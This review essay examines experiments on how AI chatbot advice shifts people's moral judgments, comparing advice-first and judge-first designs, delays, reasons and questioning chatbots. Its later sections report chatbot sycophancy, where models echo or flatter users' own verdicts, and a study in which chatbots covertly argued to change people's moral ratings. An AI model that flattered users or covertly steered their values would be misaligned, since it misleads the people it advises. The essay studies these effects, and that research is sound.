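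Random changes would also produce some of this pattern. In the everyday cases in the table, about 64% of first choices were generous. If a few participants forgot their first answer and chose again, about 64% of those among them who had first chosen selfishly would switch, compared with only 36% of those who had first chosen generously. Generous advice would look nearly twice as persuasive as selfish advice even if nobody had read it. The actual ratio was nearly three to one (30% against 11%), so forgetting probably doesn't explain all of it.

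Cases in which the advice agreed with the first choice help separate the effect of the advice from such changes. In Wolff's statistical model, an estimated 7% of selfish choosers and 3% of generous choosers switched after supporting advice, compared with 24% and 5% after opposing advice. (These estimates describe a typical participant, so they don't match the raw percentages in the table.) By these estimates, advice to be generous changed the answers of 17% of selfish choosers, while advice to be selfish changed the answers of only 2% of generous choosers. However, the difference in the effect of opposing advice on the two groups was not statistically significant, so even this contrast could be chance.

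Wolff also concludes from the slider that people moved towards the advice even when they did not switch. The analysis can't show this, because it included only cases in which the advice opposed the first choice. Everyone who received generous advice had therefore started on the selfish side, and everyone who received selfish advice had started on the generous side. In the everyday dilemmas, people who had read the AI's generous advice ended at about 66 on a 100-point scale, where higher numbers are more selfish. Those who had read its selfish advice ended at about 20. The two groups were still, on average, on the sides they had first chosen. (In places the dissertation describes the scale the other way round, but that would mean most people had switched, and few had.)

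An experiment could measure how much advice moves people's judgments by asking for a slider answer before and after the advice, or by comparing people who made the same first choice and then received opposite advice. The second comparison was possible with Wolff's data because the advice supported or opposed each choice at random.

People who rated the advice as more helpful were also more likely to switch, and this rating was the only significant predictor of switching in an analysis that included measures of wisdom and moral identity. But participants rated the advice at the same stage as they gave their final answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had accepted it. Wolff acknowledges this problem when discussing an earlier experiment in the dissertation.

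### Cadets who received opposite advice

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) followed 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in simulated command exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered a war dilemma with five options. One was to sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians, another was to do the reverse, and the other three were compromises between them.

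Each cadet judged the case three times, the first time before any advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which in this case meant sacrificing the civilians, and the cadets judged again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, even though more soldiers would die, and the cadets judged a third time.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, at almost the same rate for the robot and the human adviser. Of those 30, 28 (93%) changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer. Recording a first judgment did not firmly commit these cadets to it.

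The paper describes the other 14 as having adopted a lasting change, but its other figures suggest that the first recommendation had almost no lasting effect. Across the whole group, 20 cadets gave a final answer that differed from their first. Nineteen of them had become more protective of civilians, in line with the second recommendation, and one had become less protective.

Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians before they received any advice, and the second recommendation always favoured civilians. Cadets who changed back after it may therefore have been following the latest advice or returning to their own view. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in the opposite order would have helped to distinguish these explanations. A group that answered three times without advice would also have shown how much cadets changed their answers just because they were asked again.

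The cadets' stated reasons changed along with the advice. After the first recommendation, 49% mentioned saving the most lives and 33% mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, 22% mentioned saving the most lives and 57% mentioned protecting civilians. Very few said they were just following the adviser, and some of those advised by the robot rejected its authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet cadets advised by the robot changed their answers about as often as those advised by the human. If an interface asks for reasons only after giving advice, people may therefore give reasons they took from the advice.

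Opposite recommendations may have less effect if people see them together. In Wolff's third experiment, participants saw advice from an AI and from a human side by side before they decided. They mostly followed the advice when the two agreed, and followed each about half the time when the two disagreed. *Robots in the moral loop* also recommends that advisers present competing values together, although it did not test this. In the laptop example, the seller would see the case for the uncle and the case for the $300 on one screen.

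### Judging before and after using a chatbot

Landes and colleagues measured how far people's judgments moved on a slider after advice. In their second study, 490 people in the UK first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with five filler dilemmas. They then had three exchanges with a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with special instructions. Finally, they saw the laptop or car dilemma again, with advice that seemed to be a new response from AdviceAI but had been written beforehand, and gave a second judgment of the dilemma.

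AdviceAI gave sensible answers in the earlier exchanges to half the participants and absurd ones to the other half. It told one participant, whose teammates were not doing their share of a group project, to try "daily interpretive dance sessions". On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the advice 38 on average in the sensible version and −33 in the absurd one.

Judgments changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale. This figure counts changes in either direction, so it includes people who moved away from the advice and people who just placed the slider slightly differently the second time. In the paper's statistical model, which takes direction into account, generous advice moved people about 6 points towards the generous option if the chatbot had been sensible and about 11 points if it had been absurd. Selfish advice moved them about 18 points towards the selfish option in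 both cases. On average, people moved roughly 13 points towards the advice.

Whether the chatbot had been sensible or absurd made no significant difference. This is surprising, since Yaniv and Kleinberger found that an adviser's reputation matters in estimation tasks. Here people formed a very low opinion of the adviser and still moved towards its recommendation. One reason may be that the final advice seemed reasonable in both versions. But judging first did not lead people to discount an adviser they had good reason to doubt.

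Selfish advice produced larger changes than generous advice in this study (22 points against 15, counting changes in either direction), whereas in Wolff's experiment people switched more often after generous advice. This difference could come from how the studies measured change. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, which varied the reasons in the advice, people began at about 25 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous). Someone who starts there can move only 25 points towards generosity but 75 towards selfishness. Also, someone who falls from 40 to 18 after selfish advice has moved 22 points without switching to the selfish side.

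This arrangement was also a mild form of judge-first. Participants answered five other dilemmas and used the chatbot three times between their two judgments, so many may have partly forgotten their first answer. They also had no reason to expect that they would see this dilemma again. A seller who types "take the $300" and reads the chatbot's reply seconds later would probably feel more committed to that answer. No group judged the dilemma twice without advice, so it's unclear how much of the total change came from the advice and how much from the passage of time. The difference between the generous and selfish groups is more trustworthy, because time passed for both.

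### Comparing the two orders across studies

Wolff and Landes and colleagues also ran advice-first experiments, so it is possible to put their results for both orders on the same scale.

In the first of Wolff's experiments, 1,168 people, most of them students, chose between options in nine dilemmas, with AI advice, human advice or none. The sacrificial dilemmas included one about an overcrowded lifeboat. AI advice to respect a moral rule raised the odds of people doing so by 75%, while advice to choose the greater good had no detectable effect. People followed AI advice 54.8% of the time, an influence of about 10 points. Two of the eight dilemmas analyzed were not moral, including one about whether to take a train or a bus.

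The second experiment used 20 everyday dilemmas and 754 people. Participants followed AI advice 56% to 59% of the time, depending on how close the other person in the dilemma was, an influence of roughly 12 to 18 points. The model's estimates imply that a typical participant chose the selfish option 37% of the time without advice, 50% after selfish AI advice and 31% after generous AI advice. Comparison with the no-advice group thus shows that selfish advice moved people at least as much as generous advice. Participants followed generous advice more often because many would have chosen the generous option anyway.

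Landes and colleagues gave 189 people six everyday dilemmas, each with advice from "ChatGPT-4o" or a supposed philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read generous advice ended about 13 points further towards the generous option than people who read selfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but his advice influenced them no more than the AI's did.

In the table, percentage points describe choices between two options, and slider points describe positions on a 100-point scale. The figures for Wolff's judge-first experiment are upper limits because they don't subtract the people who switched after advice that supported their first judgment.

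| Experiment | Order | Dilemmas | Influence of AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolff, first | Advice-first | Eight, mostly moral | About 10 percentage points |
| Wolff, fourth | Judge-first | Two sacrificial | At most 10 percentage points |
| Wolff, second | Advice-first | Twenty everyday | About 12 to 18 percentage points |
| Wolff, fourth | Judge-first | Two everyday | At most 16 percentage points |
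| Landes and colleagues, first | Advice-first | Six everyday | About 13 slider points |
| Landes and colleagues, second | Judge-first | Two everyday | About 24 to 29 slider points |

In Wolff's experiments, advice appears to have had a similar influence in both orders on a common scale, although a switching rate of 13.1% looks small beside a following rate of 55% or more. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, advice had about twice as much influence when people judged first. Taken at face value, the table gives no sign that judging first makes people more independent.

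But the comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and used-car dilemmas for their second study because AI advice on them had worked in the first, whereas the 13-point figure is an average over all six dilemmas. One would expect that choice to produce a larger effect in the second study, whatever the order.

Wolff's second experiment presented its advice as the majority view of people who had answered the same dilemmas, while the fourth attributed it to ChatGPT or to a single previous participant. Participants in the first two experiments picked one of two options. In the fourth, they gave their final answer on a slider, where a small movement near the middle counted as a switch.

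The second experiment may not have been advice-first. Wolff groups it with the experiments that gave advice before the decision, and says its methods were largely the same as those of the first. But in the description of the procedure, participants made an initial choice before they saw the advice. If that is accurate, the everyday comparison in the table is between two judge-first experiments, and their similar results would be unsurprising.

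All the choices were also hypothetical. People in these experiments first saw each dilemma on a screen, and they may have formed a judgment only because they were asked for one. Someone who really has promised a laptop to an uncle may have thought about it for days before opening a chatbot. A judge-first step might then add little, because the person already has a view, or it might matter more, because typing the view makes it harder to give up.

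An experiment could settle whether judging first reduces the influence of advice by randomly assigning people to advice-first and judge-first groups and giving both groups the same dilemma and texts. If each person judged one dilemma, it would need roughly 3,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in influence from 20 percentage points to 10. It would need more if it included a group that answered twice without advice, and fewer if each person judged several dilemmas.

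## Experiments on delay and reasons in moral judgment

An interface can make people wait or work through reasons without first asking for their judgment. Both designs assume that people judge differently, and preferably better, when they think longer or examine the arguments more closely. Psychologists have often tested this assumption on moral questions, mostly without AI. Studies comparing chatbot advice that gives reasons with advice that doesn't have found conflicting results.

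### Time to think

In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene had people read about adult siblings who have consensual sex, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that this is morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had extra time to think. This would be the ideal result for a designer, because it would mean that a delay makes people more discerning and not just more stubborn.

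Larger experiments did not confirm the effect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two replications with Czech students, who had either two minutes to reflect on the argument or no time. In the first, with 347 students, neither the time nor the strength of the argument made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, but having two minutes to reflect did not increase its advantage. The researchers concluded that the original effect either does not exist or depends on the setting or the people.

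The students had two minutes to think about an argument, whereas the wait in the food experiment lasted thirty seconds and came before any advice. If the longer delay did not make people more sensitive to the quality of an argument, a shorter wait with no argument to consider seems unlikely to. However, the sibling case is an unusual test because many people condemn the siblings whatever the argument. They may be more open to persuasion about a laptop.

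Paxton and colleagues also tried to make people more reflective by giving them trick questions before moral dilemmas. Those people were then more willing to harm one person to save several. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the paper's results. In the one it describes, the trick questions had no such effect. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, add that the effects of hurrying people have also been hard to replicate. They suggest that one reason may be that these methods don't change how much people reflect. Making people wait may also fail to change this.

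Experiments on time pressure have also produced conflicting results. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, some found that hurried people are less willing to sacrifice one person for several, some found them more willing, and others found no difference. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave the trolley problem to 119 Japanese students. The share who would sacrifice one person was 52.9% when they answered intuitively, 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion. These percentages correspond to 63, 52 and 44 of the 119, so the same students apparently answered all three times, and some of the change may come from being asked again.

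A delay did have an effect in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, where participants could punish partners who had failed to cooperate. Participants who had to wait, and were encouraged to think, punished more. This was true even of those who had not cooperated either, whose punishment the researchers call hypocritical.

### A fast answer and then a slow one

*Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) describes another way to test what thinking adds, called the two-response method. Participants first answer a dilemma under a strict deadline while memorising a complex visual pattern, which leaves them little capacity to deliberate. They then see the dilemma again and take as long as they like to give a final answer.

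Bago and De Neys used this method in 2019 to test a dual-process theory of moral judgment. They gave people sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. The vast majority of those who accepted the harm in their final answer had already accepted it in their hurried first answer. According to the theory, they should have refused at first and then changed their minds, because "do not harm" is the fast, intuitive answer and it takes slow thinking to overrule it.

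Similar experiments have used economic games in which people choose whether to keep money or share it, a choice closer to the laptop dilemma. In these games too, most of the selfish choices and most of the generous ones matched people's first responses.

*Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a reply to De Neys, accepts that the conflict in sacrificial dilemmas is not between a fast process and a slow one. It argues that the conflict still comes from two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational, and cites studies of people with brain damage as the best evidence. Even on this view, a person can feel drawn to both answers within seconds.

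These results are partly reassuring for a judge-first design, because answering first doesn't usually tie people to a snap judgment they would soon have abandoned. A seller who quickly marks "take the $300" would probably have given the same answer after a few minutes of thought. Some of the stability may come from commitment, since participants had already given one answer, but people can easily disown an answer they gave under time pressure.

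The results are less encouraging for designs that make people wait. If people who think for longer mostly return to their first judgment, a delay alone will seldom change it. They probably need something new to think about, such as a fact they missed or an objection they had not considered.

De Neys also warns against assuming that the slow answer is right. Psychologists came to associate slow thinking with correct answers because of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The association is unreliable even in arithmetic. De Neys cites an experiment in which people with greater mental capacity did worse on some problems because they worked through every step and made mistakes, when a shortcut would have worked. Nobody can check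 the slow answer to a moral dilemma the way they can check the price of the ball.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Gouiran and Cova report that people who think more reflectively are more likely to call it permissible to sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to say that one ought to. In two further studies, with 455 and 428 people, they found that reflective people were also more lenient about minor wrongs, and that this leniency helped explain the pattern. Users, especially reflective ones, may therefore answer a judge-first prompt differently if it is worded "Would it be all right to take the $300?" rather than "What should you do?"

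### Advice with and without reasons

Chatbots usually explain their advice. It matters for design whether the explanation or the recommendation alone persuades users, because a step that makes them examine reasons can do little if the recommendation has already persuaded them.

Krügel and colleagues asked 1,269 people about the footbridge case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. Participants first read an exchange in which ChatGPT advised either for or against pushing, using real answers from December 2022. For about half the participants, the researchers removed the argument and kept only the sentence of advice. They told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor" and hid any sign of ChatGPT. The table gives the share of people who judged pushing right after each kind of advice. Influence is the difference between the two shares.

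| Adviser | Argument given? | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

ChatGPT's advice was very influential, but less so with an argument than without one. Chance could explain this difference. Even so, a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that arguments could have added at most about 3 points to the advice's influence.

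Participants did notice the arguments, rating ChatGPT's advice 3.95 out of 6 for plausibility when it included an argument and 3.29 when it did not. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice as an easy way out, and afterwards find reasons for having followed it. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible than others rated identical advice from the moral advisor, as if to make up for the chatbot's lack of moral authority. The arguments may also have added little because anyone who has read the case already knows the main reason on each side.

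Landes and colleagues found a similar result in their third study, in which 663 people recorded a judgment before getting advice. They repeated the procedure of their second study, except that the AdviceAI chatbot was always sensible in the earlier exchanges and always recommended the selfish option at the end. One group read the usual reasons for the recommendation. A second group read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to match the length. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

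On the 100-point scale, the bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply that good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference was not significant. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the generous option instead, which the researchers had not predicted.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a rule of thumb, accepting advice if it seems good enough. On this account, readers check the reasons for obvious faults but don't weigh them. Of the three texts, only the absurd one failed this check.

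That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The paper's statistics are compatible with good reasons adding as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of the bare recommendation. Readers of the bare recommendation could also have supplied the reason themselves, since the summary reminded them that they could get $300 online. Anyone who thought of the extra $100 was responding to a reason, even though the chatbot never gave it.

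Still, neither experiment found that good reasons clearly helped. Only the participants in the experiment by Landes and colleagues had judged first, and recording a judgment did not by itself make them read closely enough for good reasons to stand out. A fairer test of judging first would avoid the long gap between the two judgments.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons made a large difference. At the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank, they tested 165 people on 18 trolley-type dilemmas. A control group answered alone. Another group answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same answers. Two more groups heard a recorded synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only the voice's answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising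 harm. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave an answer that most people would reject.

People conformed significantly more to the AI that gave reasons than to the AI that did not, and about as much as they did to the six actors. But many who agreed with the actors did so only in public. In that group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the ones people wrote down privately. Only 2.6% differed with the AI that gave reasons, so people in that group seem to have believed the answers they gave aloud.

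However, the paper's measure of conformity is confusing. Venerina and colleagues calculated how far each person's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. This makes sense if the predicted answers were the AI's. But the paper also describes them as derived from the control group, which heard no AI, and in that case a smaller distance would mean less conformity. The interviews support the researchers' reading. People who had heard reasons tended to describe the AI as a guide, while those who had heard none dismissed it as "a soulless machine" or not yet fully trained.

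### Why reasons mattered in only one experiment

Repeated strange advice may explain why the results conflict. Participants in the Russian experiment heard the AI give an unpopular answer 12 times. They may have come to think it was broken when it gave no reasons, whereas a justification could make the same answers look principled. By contrast, Krügel and colleagues gave people only one piece of advice, and the chatbot in the third study by Landes and colleagues had given sensible advice until then. Reasons may matter most when people already have grounds to doubt the adviser.

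This would also fit the second study by Landes and colleagues, in which people followed a chatbot that had just given them absurd advice. The chatbot gave sensible reasons for its final recommendation, which may be why people still followed it. Researchers could test this by repeating the study and giving half the participants the final recommendation without reasons. If this explanation is right, those participants should no longer be influenced by the absurd chatbot but should still be influenced by the sensible one.

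The justifications may also have made the AI seem qualified. One of them cited the principle of double effect, which concerns harms that a person foresees but does not intend. A participant who heard the AI's reasons said that it probably had "all these moral norms uploaded into him". People can be impressed by philosophical language without judging whether the principle applies. A fairer test of whether they weigh reasons would include a justification that sounds learned but is irrelevant to the case.

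The form of the advice also differed. People can skim a written argument or skip to the recommendation, but participants in the laboratory had to listen until the voice finished before they could answer, so the spoken version was in effect a mild forcing design. None of the three experiments tested these explanations separately, and the Russian experiment had only about 41 people in each group.

### A chatbot that asks questions

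A chatbot can ask for reasons instead of giving them. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural science to public policy, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The 3,793 participants, from the UK and the US, worked through several scenarios. One group had no AI, and a second could choose to use a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to message the chatbot at least once before answering. The fourth had to do the same, but its chatbot was told to withhold answers and ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

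One scenario was the trolley problem, in two versions. In one, Denise can switch a train to a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, Frank can shove a large man off a bridge to stop the train. Without AI, about 85% of people accepted the switch and about 14% accepted the shove, a gap of 71 percentage points. With the questioning chatbot, the gap was significantly smaller, at about 56 points, mainly because acceptance of the shove rose to about 27%. The chatbots that were free to give a recommendation did not significantly change the gap.

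BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice similarities between the cases and so judge them more consistently. But the main analysis appears to compare people who saw the shove first with people who saw the switch first. If so, each person had read only one case when they answered and had no other case to compare it with. The questions may instead have made people more willing to accept an act they would otherwise have rejected at once.

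A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, either. BIT points out that a follower of Kant would say the cases really are different, because Frank uses the man as a means. On questions with better and worse answers, the questioning chatbot showed no significant benefit. For example, people without AI were 29 points more likely to keep an inferior meeting room if they had already paid for it in full than if they had paid only a deposit. A chatbot that gave direct answers reduced this difference to 16 points, while the questioning chatbot reduced it only to about 24.

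Only 65% of participants with the questioning chatbot finished, compared with 70% of those with the chatbot that gave direct answers and 94% of those without AI. Most of the dropout therefore seems to come from having to use a chatbot at all. This dropout weakens the result, because the people who stayed may have differed from those who left. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the effect on the trolley problem could shrink substantially or reverse.

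The questioning chatbot did not strictly force participants to reflect, because they could type "help", glance at its questions and move on without answering. It also gave no recommendation, so the experiment did not test whether questions help people use advice well.

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices* examined a more direct request, asking people to think about their reasons. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that people who did so became more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against killing, but no more sensitive to consequences. Asking for reasons may therefore favour norms over consequences. If the same happens with everyday dilemmas, a seller who has to give reasons may think more about the promise without thinking more about what $100 would buy.

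### What an engagement step would have to make people do

If a bare recommendation can move people about as far as an argued one, any step meant to make them engage with the reasons should come before the recommendation. The finding that the cadets' stated reasons followed the latest advice also supports this order. The chatbot could first set out considerations for both options and ask the seller to assess them, then give its own view. Including both sides would also help offset any bias from asking for reasons.

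The step should also require people to judge a particular reason. They can answer "Have you thought this through?" with one click, and if asked to list reasons, they can write down whatever supports the answer they already had. A better question could come from GPT-4o's case for taking the $300, which includes the claim that the uncle will probably understand. Nothing in the dilemma supports this. An interface could highlight the claim and ask the seller, who is in a better position to know than the chatbot, "Is this true of your uncle?" If the answer is no, there is one less reason to take the $300.

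People seem able to reject claims about sentient laptops without help, so a test of such a step would need subtler errors, like the false claim that the uncle has already bought another laptop. The test should also include a recommendation without reasons, because if the step works, sound reasons should begin to persuade people more than no reasons.

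## How chatbots respond once they know the user's judgment

In the experiments by Wolff and by Landes and colleagues, the advice was ready before participants gave their first judgment, so their answers could not change its wording. An ordinary chatbot writes its reply after processing everything the user has typed, so if the seller writes "I would take the $300" in the chat, the advice may lean towards that view or against it.

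### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, is easy to recognise when a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Such a clear test is rarely possible for moral questions, so researchers have mostly relied on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether the writer was in the wrong.

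Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts whose writers had lost the forum's vote. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. This treats the forum's verdict as the standard, but the result held when the researchers used paid online workers' judgments instead.

ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, includes a test that depends less on the vote. The model reads each party's account of the same conflict separately. If it clears both, telling each that they were not in the wrong, it has probably sided with whoever was asking. In spring 2026, Klem and Peters ran this test on four chatbots, using both the public websites and the developer interfaces that most researchers use (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language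 models*, 2026). The table shows how often each model cleared both parties across about 1,000 conflicts.

| Model | Public website | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

These figures may overstate sycophancy because the models could answer only that the writer was or was not at fault. A model that treated a conflict as nobody's fault would clear both parties without flattering either. The gap between the columns also suggests that results from other research using a developer interface may not apply to the chatbot that the public uses.

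In these tests, users told a story from their own side. A judge-first step adds an explicit verdict, and evidence on its effect is mixed. *SWAY* (2026), whose test questions included Reddit conflicts, reports that models were most sycophantic when the user stated a view most firmly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which someone doesn't tip when picking up food. In 14 of 15 attempts, a model said this was not wrong. When the user added "I think the author is in the wrong", the model agreed in 4 of 5 attempts. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often one sentence reverses a verdict.

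Models seem to follow a user's criticism, as in that example, more readily than approval. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, gave three GPT-5.4 models morally ambiguous scenarios with and without a user's rating. The models moved towards negative ratings fairly consistently, but strongly positive ratings had little effect or moved them the other way.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a similar pattern in older models, using edited versions of 2,939 Reddit conflicts. When the writer said something like "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share of verdicts against the writer rose by 1.9 percentage points. When the writer reported that other people disapproved, verdicts shifted against the writer by 4.3 points. A seller who insists nothing is wrong with taking the $300 might therefore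 meet slightly more criticism than one who only asks.

The form of the question affected the verdicts far more than a line of self-defence did. On a smaller set of cases, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared a prompt that demanded a verdict with one that only told the story. The chatbots blamed the writer alone in 38.2% of replies to the first prompt and 9.2% of replies to the second, and 21% of replies to the second gave no verdict. People who ask a chatbot about a promise rarely demand a verdict from a fixed list, so they may seldom hear that they are in the wrong, whatever they typed first.

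### When an echo passes for a second opinion

Suppose 100 sellers type "I would take the $300". Without that sentence, the chatbot would have advised 50 of them to take the money and 50 to keep the promise. Suppose also that it switches to agreeing in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. It then tells 75 sellers that they are right, including 25 it would have disagreed with if they hadn't given their judgment first. None of the 75 can tell whether the chatbot would have agreed anyway. These numbers are invented, but the chatbot in the trial by Everett and colleagues did echo doctors' diagnoses in this way.

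Such agreement can change what people intend to do next. In the most realistic of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing model felt about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict. Participants also trusted the endorsing model more and were more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair" even when it had only repeated their own view.

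The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. A chatbot that avoids taking sides may therefore still reassure the seller.

Sycophancy could also mislead researchers who test judge-first designs. Suppose one seller in five switches after opposing advice and nobody switches after supporting advice. If the chatbot has not received the sellers' judgments, it opposes 50 of the 100, so 10 switch. If it has received them, it opposes only 25, so 5 switch. The judge-first design would seem to make people more independent, but fewer switched only because the chatbot disagreed with fewer of them.

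Counting recommendations would miss some echoes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists less obvious forms of agreement, such as leaving out an uncomfortable consideration, matching the user's certainty, or deferring to the user when the model should engage critically. A reply could agree with the seller without recommending anything, by not mentioning that the uncle is counting on the laptop.

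### A chatbot that argues against the user's rating

A chatbot given the user's judgment can also argue against it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants read about eight moderately wrong acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral each one was from 1 to 9. For four of the acts, a chatbot received the rating and tried for five minutes to change it without revealing its aim. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, participants chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

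| What the chatbot did | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings rose by 1.25 points when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell by half a point when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later both shifts were slightly larger, but the increase since the chat was not significant, despite the abstract's claim that the effect strengthened. How severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently.

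Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the influence, but do not report asking them about it directly.

Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. People who happen to give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, and those who give an unusually low one tend to give a higher one. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. The neutral chats in the table don't rule out this explanation, because they combine high and low first ratings, whose changes can cancel out.

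The researchers therefore analyzed the high and low ratings separately. Neither changed significantly right after the neutral chats, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate shifts. By the second week, however, high ratings had also fallen after the neutral chats, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed. The researchers don't report testing whether a gap remained after two weeks between acts with similar first ratings, so it is uncertain how much of the lasting change came from the chatbot.

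The neutral chats do not rule out the possibility that thinking about the manager for five minutes changes people's ratings, whatever the chatbot argues. A better experiment would randomly assign the direction of the chatbot's arguments, so that some people who gave a rating of 7 heard arguments for leniency and others heard arguments for strictness. Giving the user's rating to only half of the chatbots would then show whether that information made them more persuasive.

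Ordinary chatbots do not have these instructions. But a recorded first judgment would give a company the information it needed to steer each user in a different direction, if it wanted to.

### Invented feedback about the user's values

A chatbot could also use a person's first judgment to tell them what they care about. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of made-up feedback of this kind. Participants repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. One patient would live longer, and the other had more dependent children. An "AI" told participants which of these features they cared about, but the researchers had assigned the statement at random.

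In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read the assessment and made the same ten choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect on their choices. In the second study, with 322 people, the assessment came before any kidney choices and after a short questionnaire that it could plausibly have been based on. People who read that they put life expectancy first chose the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% among people who got no assessment. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Telling people that they put dependants first made no detectable difference.

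The third study, with 369 people, again found no significant effect of the AI's assessment. But when the same statement about life expectancy came from "expert psychologists", people chose the longer-lived patient 60% of the time, significantly more than the 40% without an assessment. The three studies are therefore weak evidence that invented AI feedback changes moral choices, and stronger evidence that invented feedback from a respected source can.

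The null result in the first study is mildly encouraging for judge-first designs. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may have settled on a rule during their first ten choices and so resisted the feedback. But the second study also changed the wording of the assessment and made the choices more complex, so the order may not explain the difference. The feedback was also unrelated to people's choices. A chatbot that has read the seller's answer could offer something more believable, such as "You value practical results over family ties", but nobody has tested whether that would have more effect.

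### Hiding the judgment from the model

An interface can ask for the user's judgment without passing it to the model. The seller first enters the facts of the dilemma, then, in a separate box, marks +40 on the slider and writes "I would take the $300 and explain." The interface stores this answer and sends the model only the facts, in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

Suppose the model recommends keeping the promise because the uncle may have stopped looking for another laptop. The interface shows the seller both answers side by side, with a prompt to check whether the uncle has stopped looking. The seller can keep the first answer or move the slider. If the model had recommended taking the $300, the seller would at least know that the model had not copied the stored answer.

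A simpler method is to show the model the judgment and tell it to ignore it. *SWAY* reports that this instruction reduced sycophancy only partly, and least when the user's view was firmest. Having the model consider both the user's assumption and its opposite before answering brought sycophancy close to zero. But one model, Claude Haiku, overcorrected on some non-moral questions and tended to disagree with the user. Hiding the judgment avoids this risk because the model has nothing to correct for.

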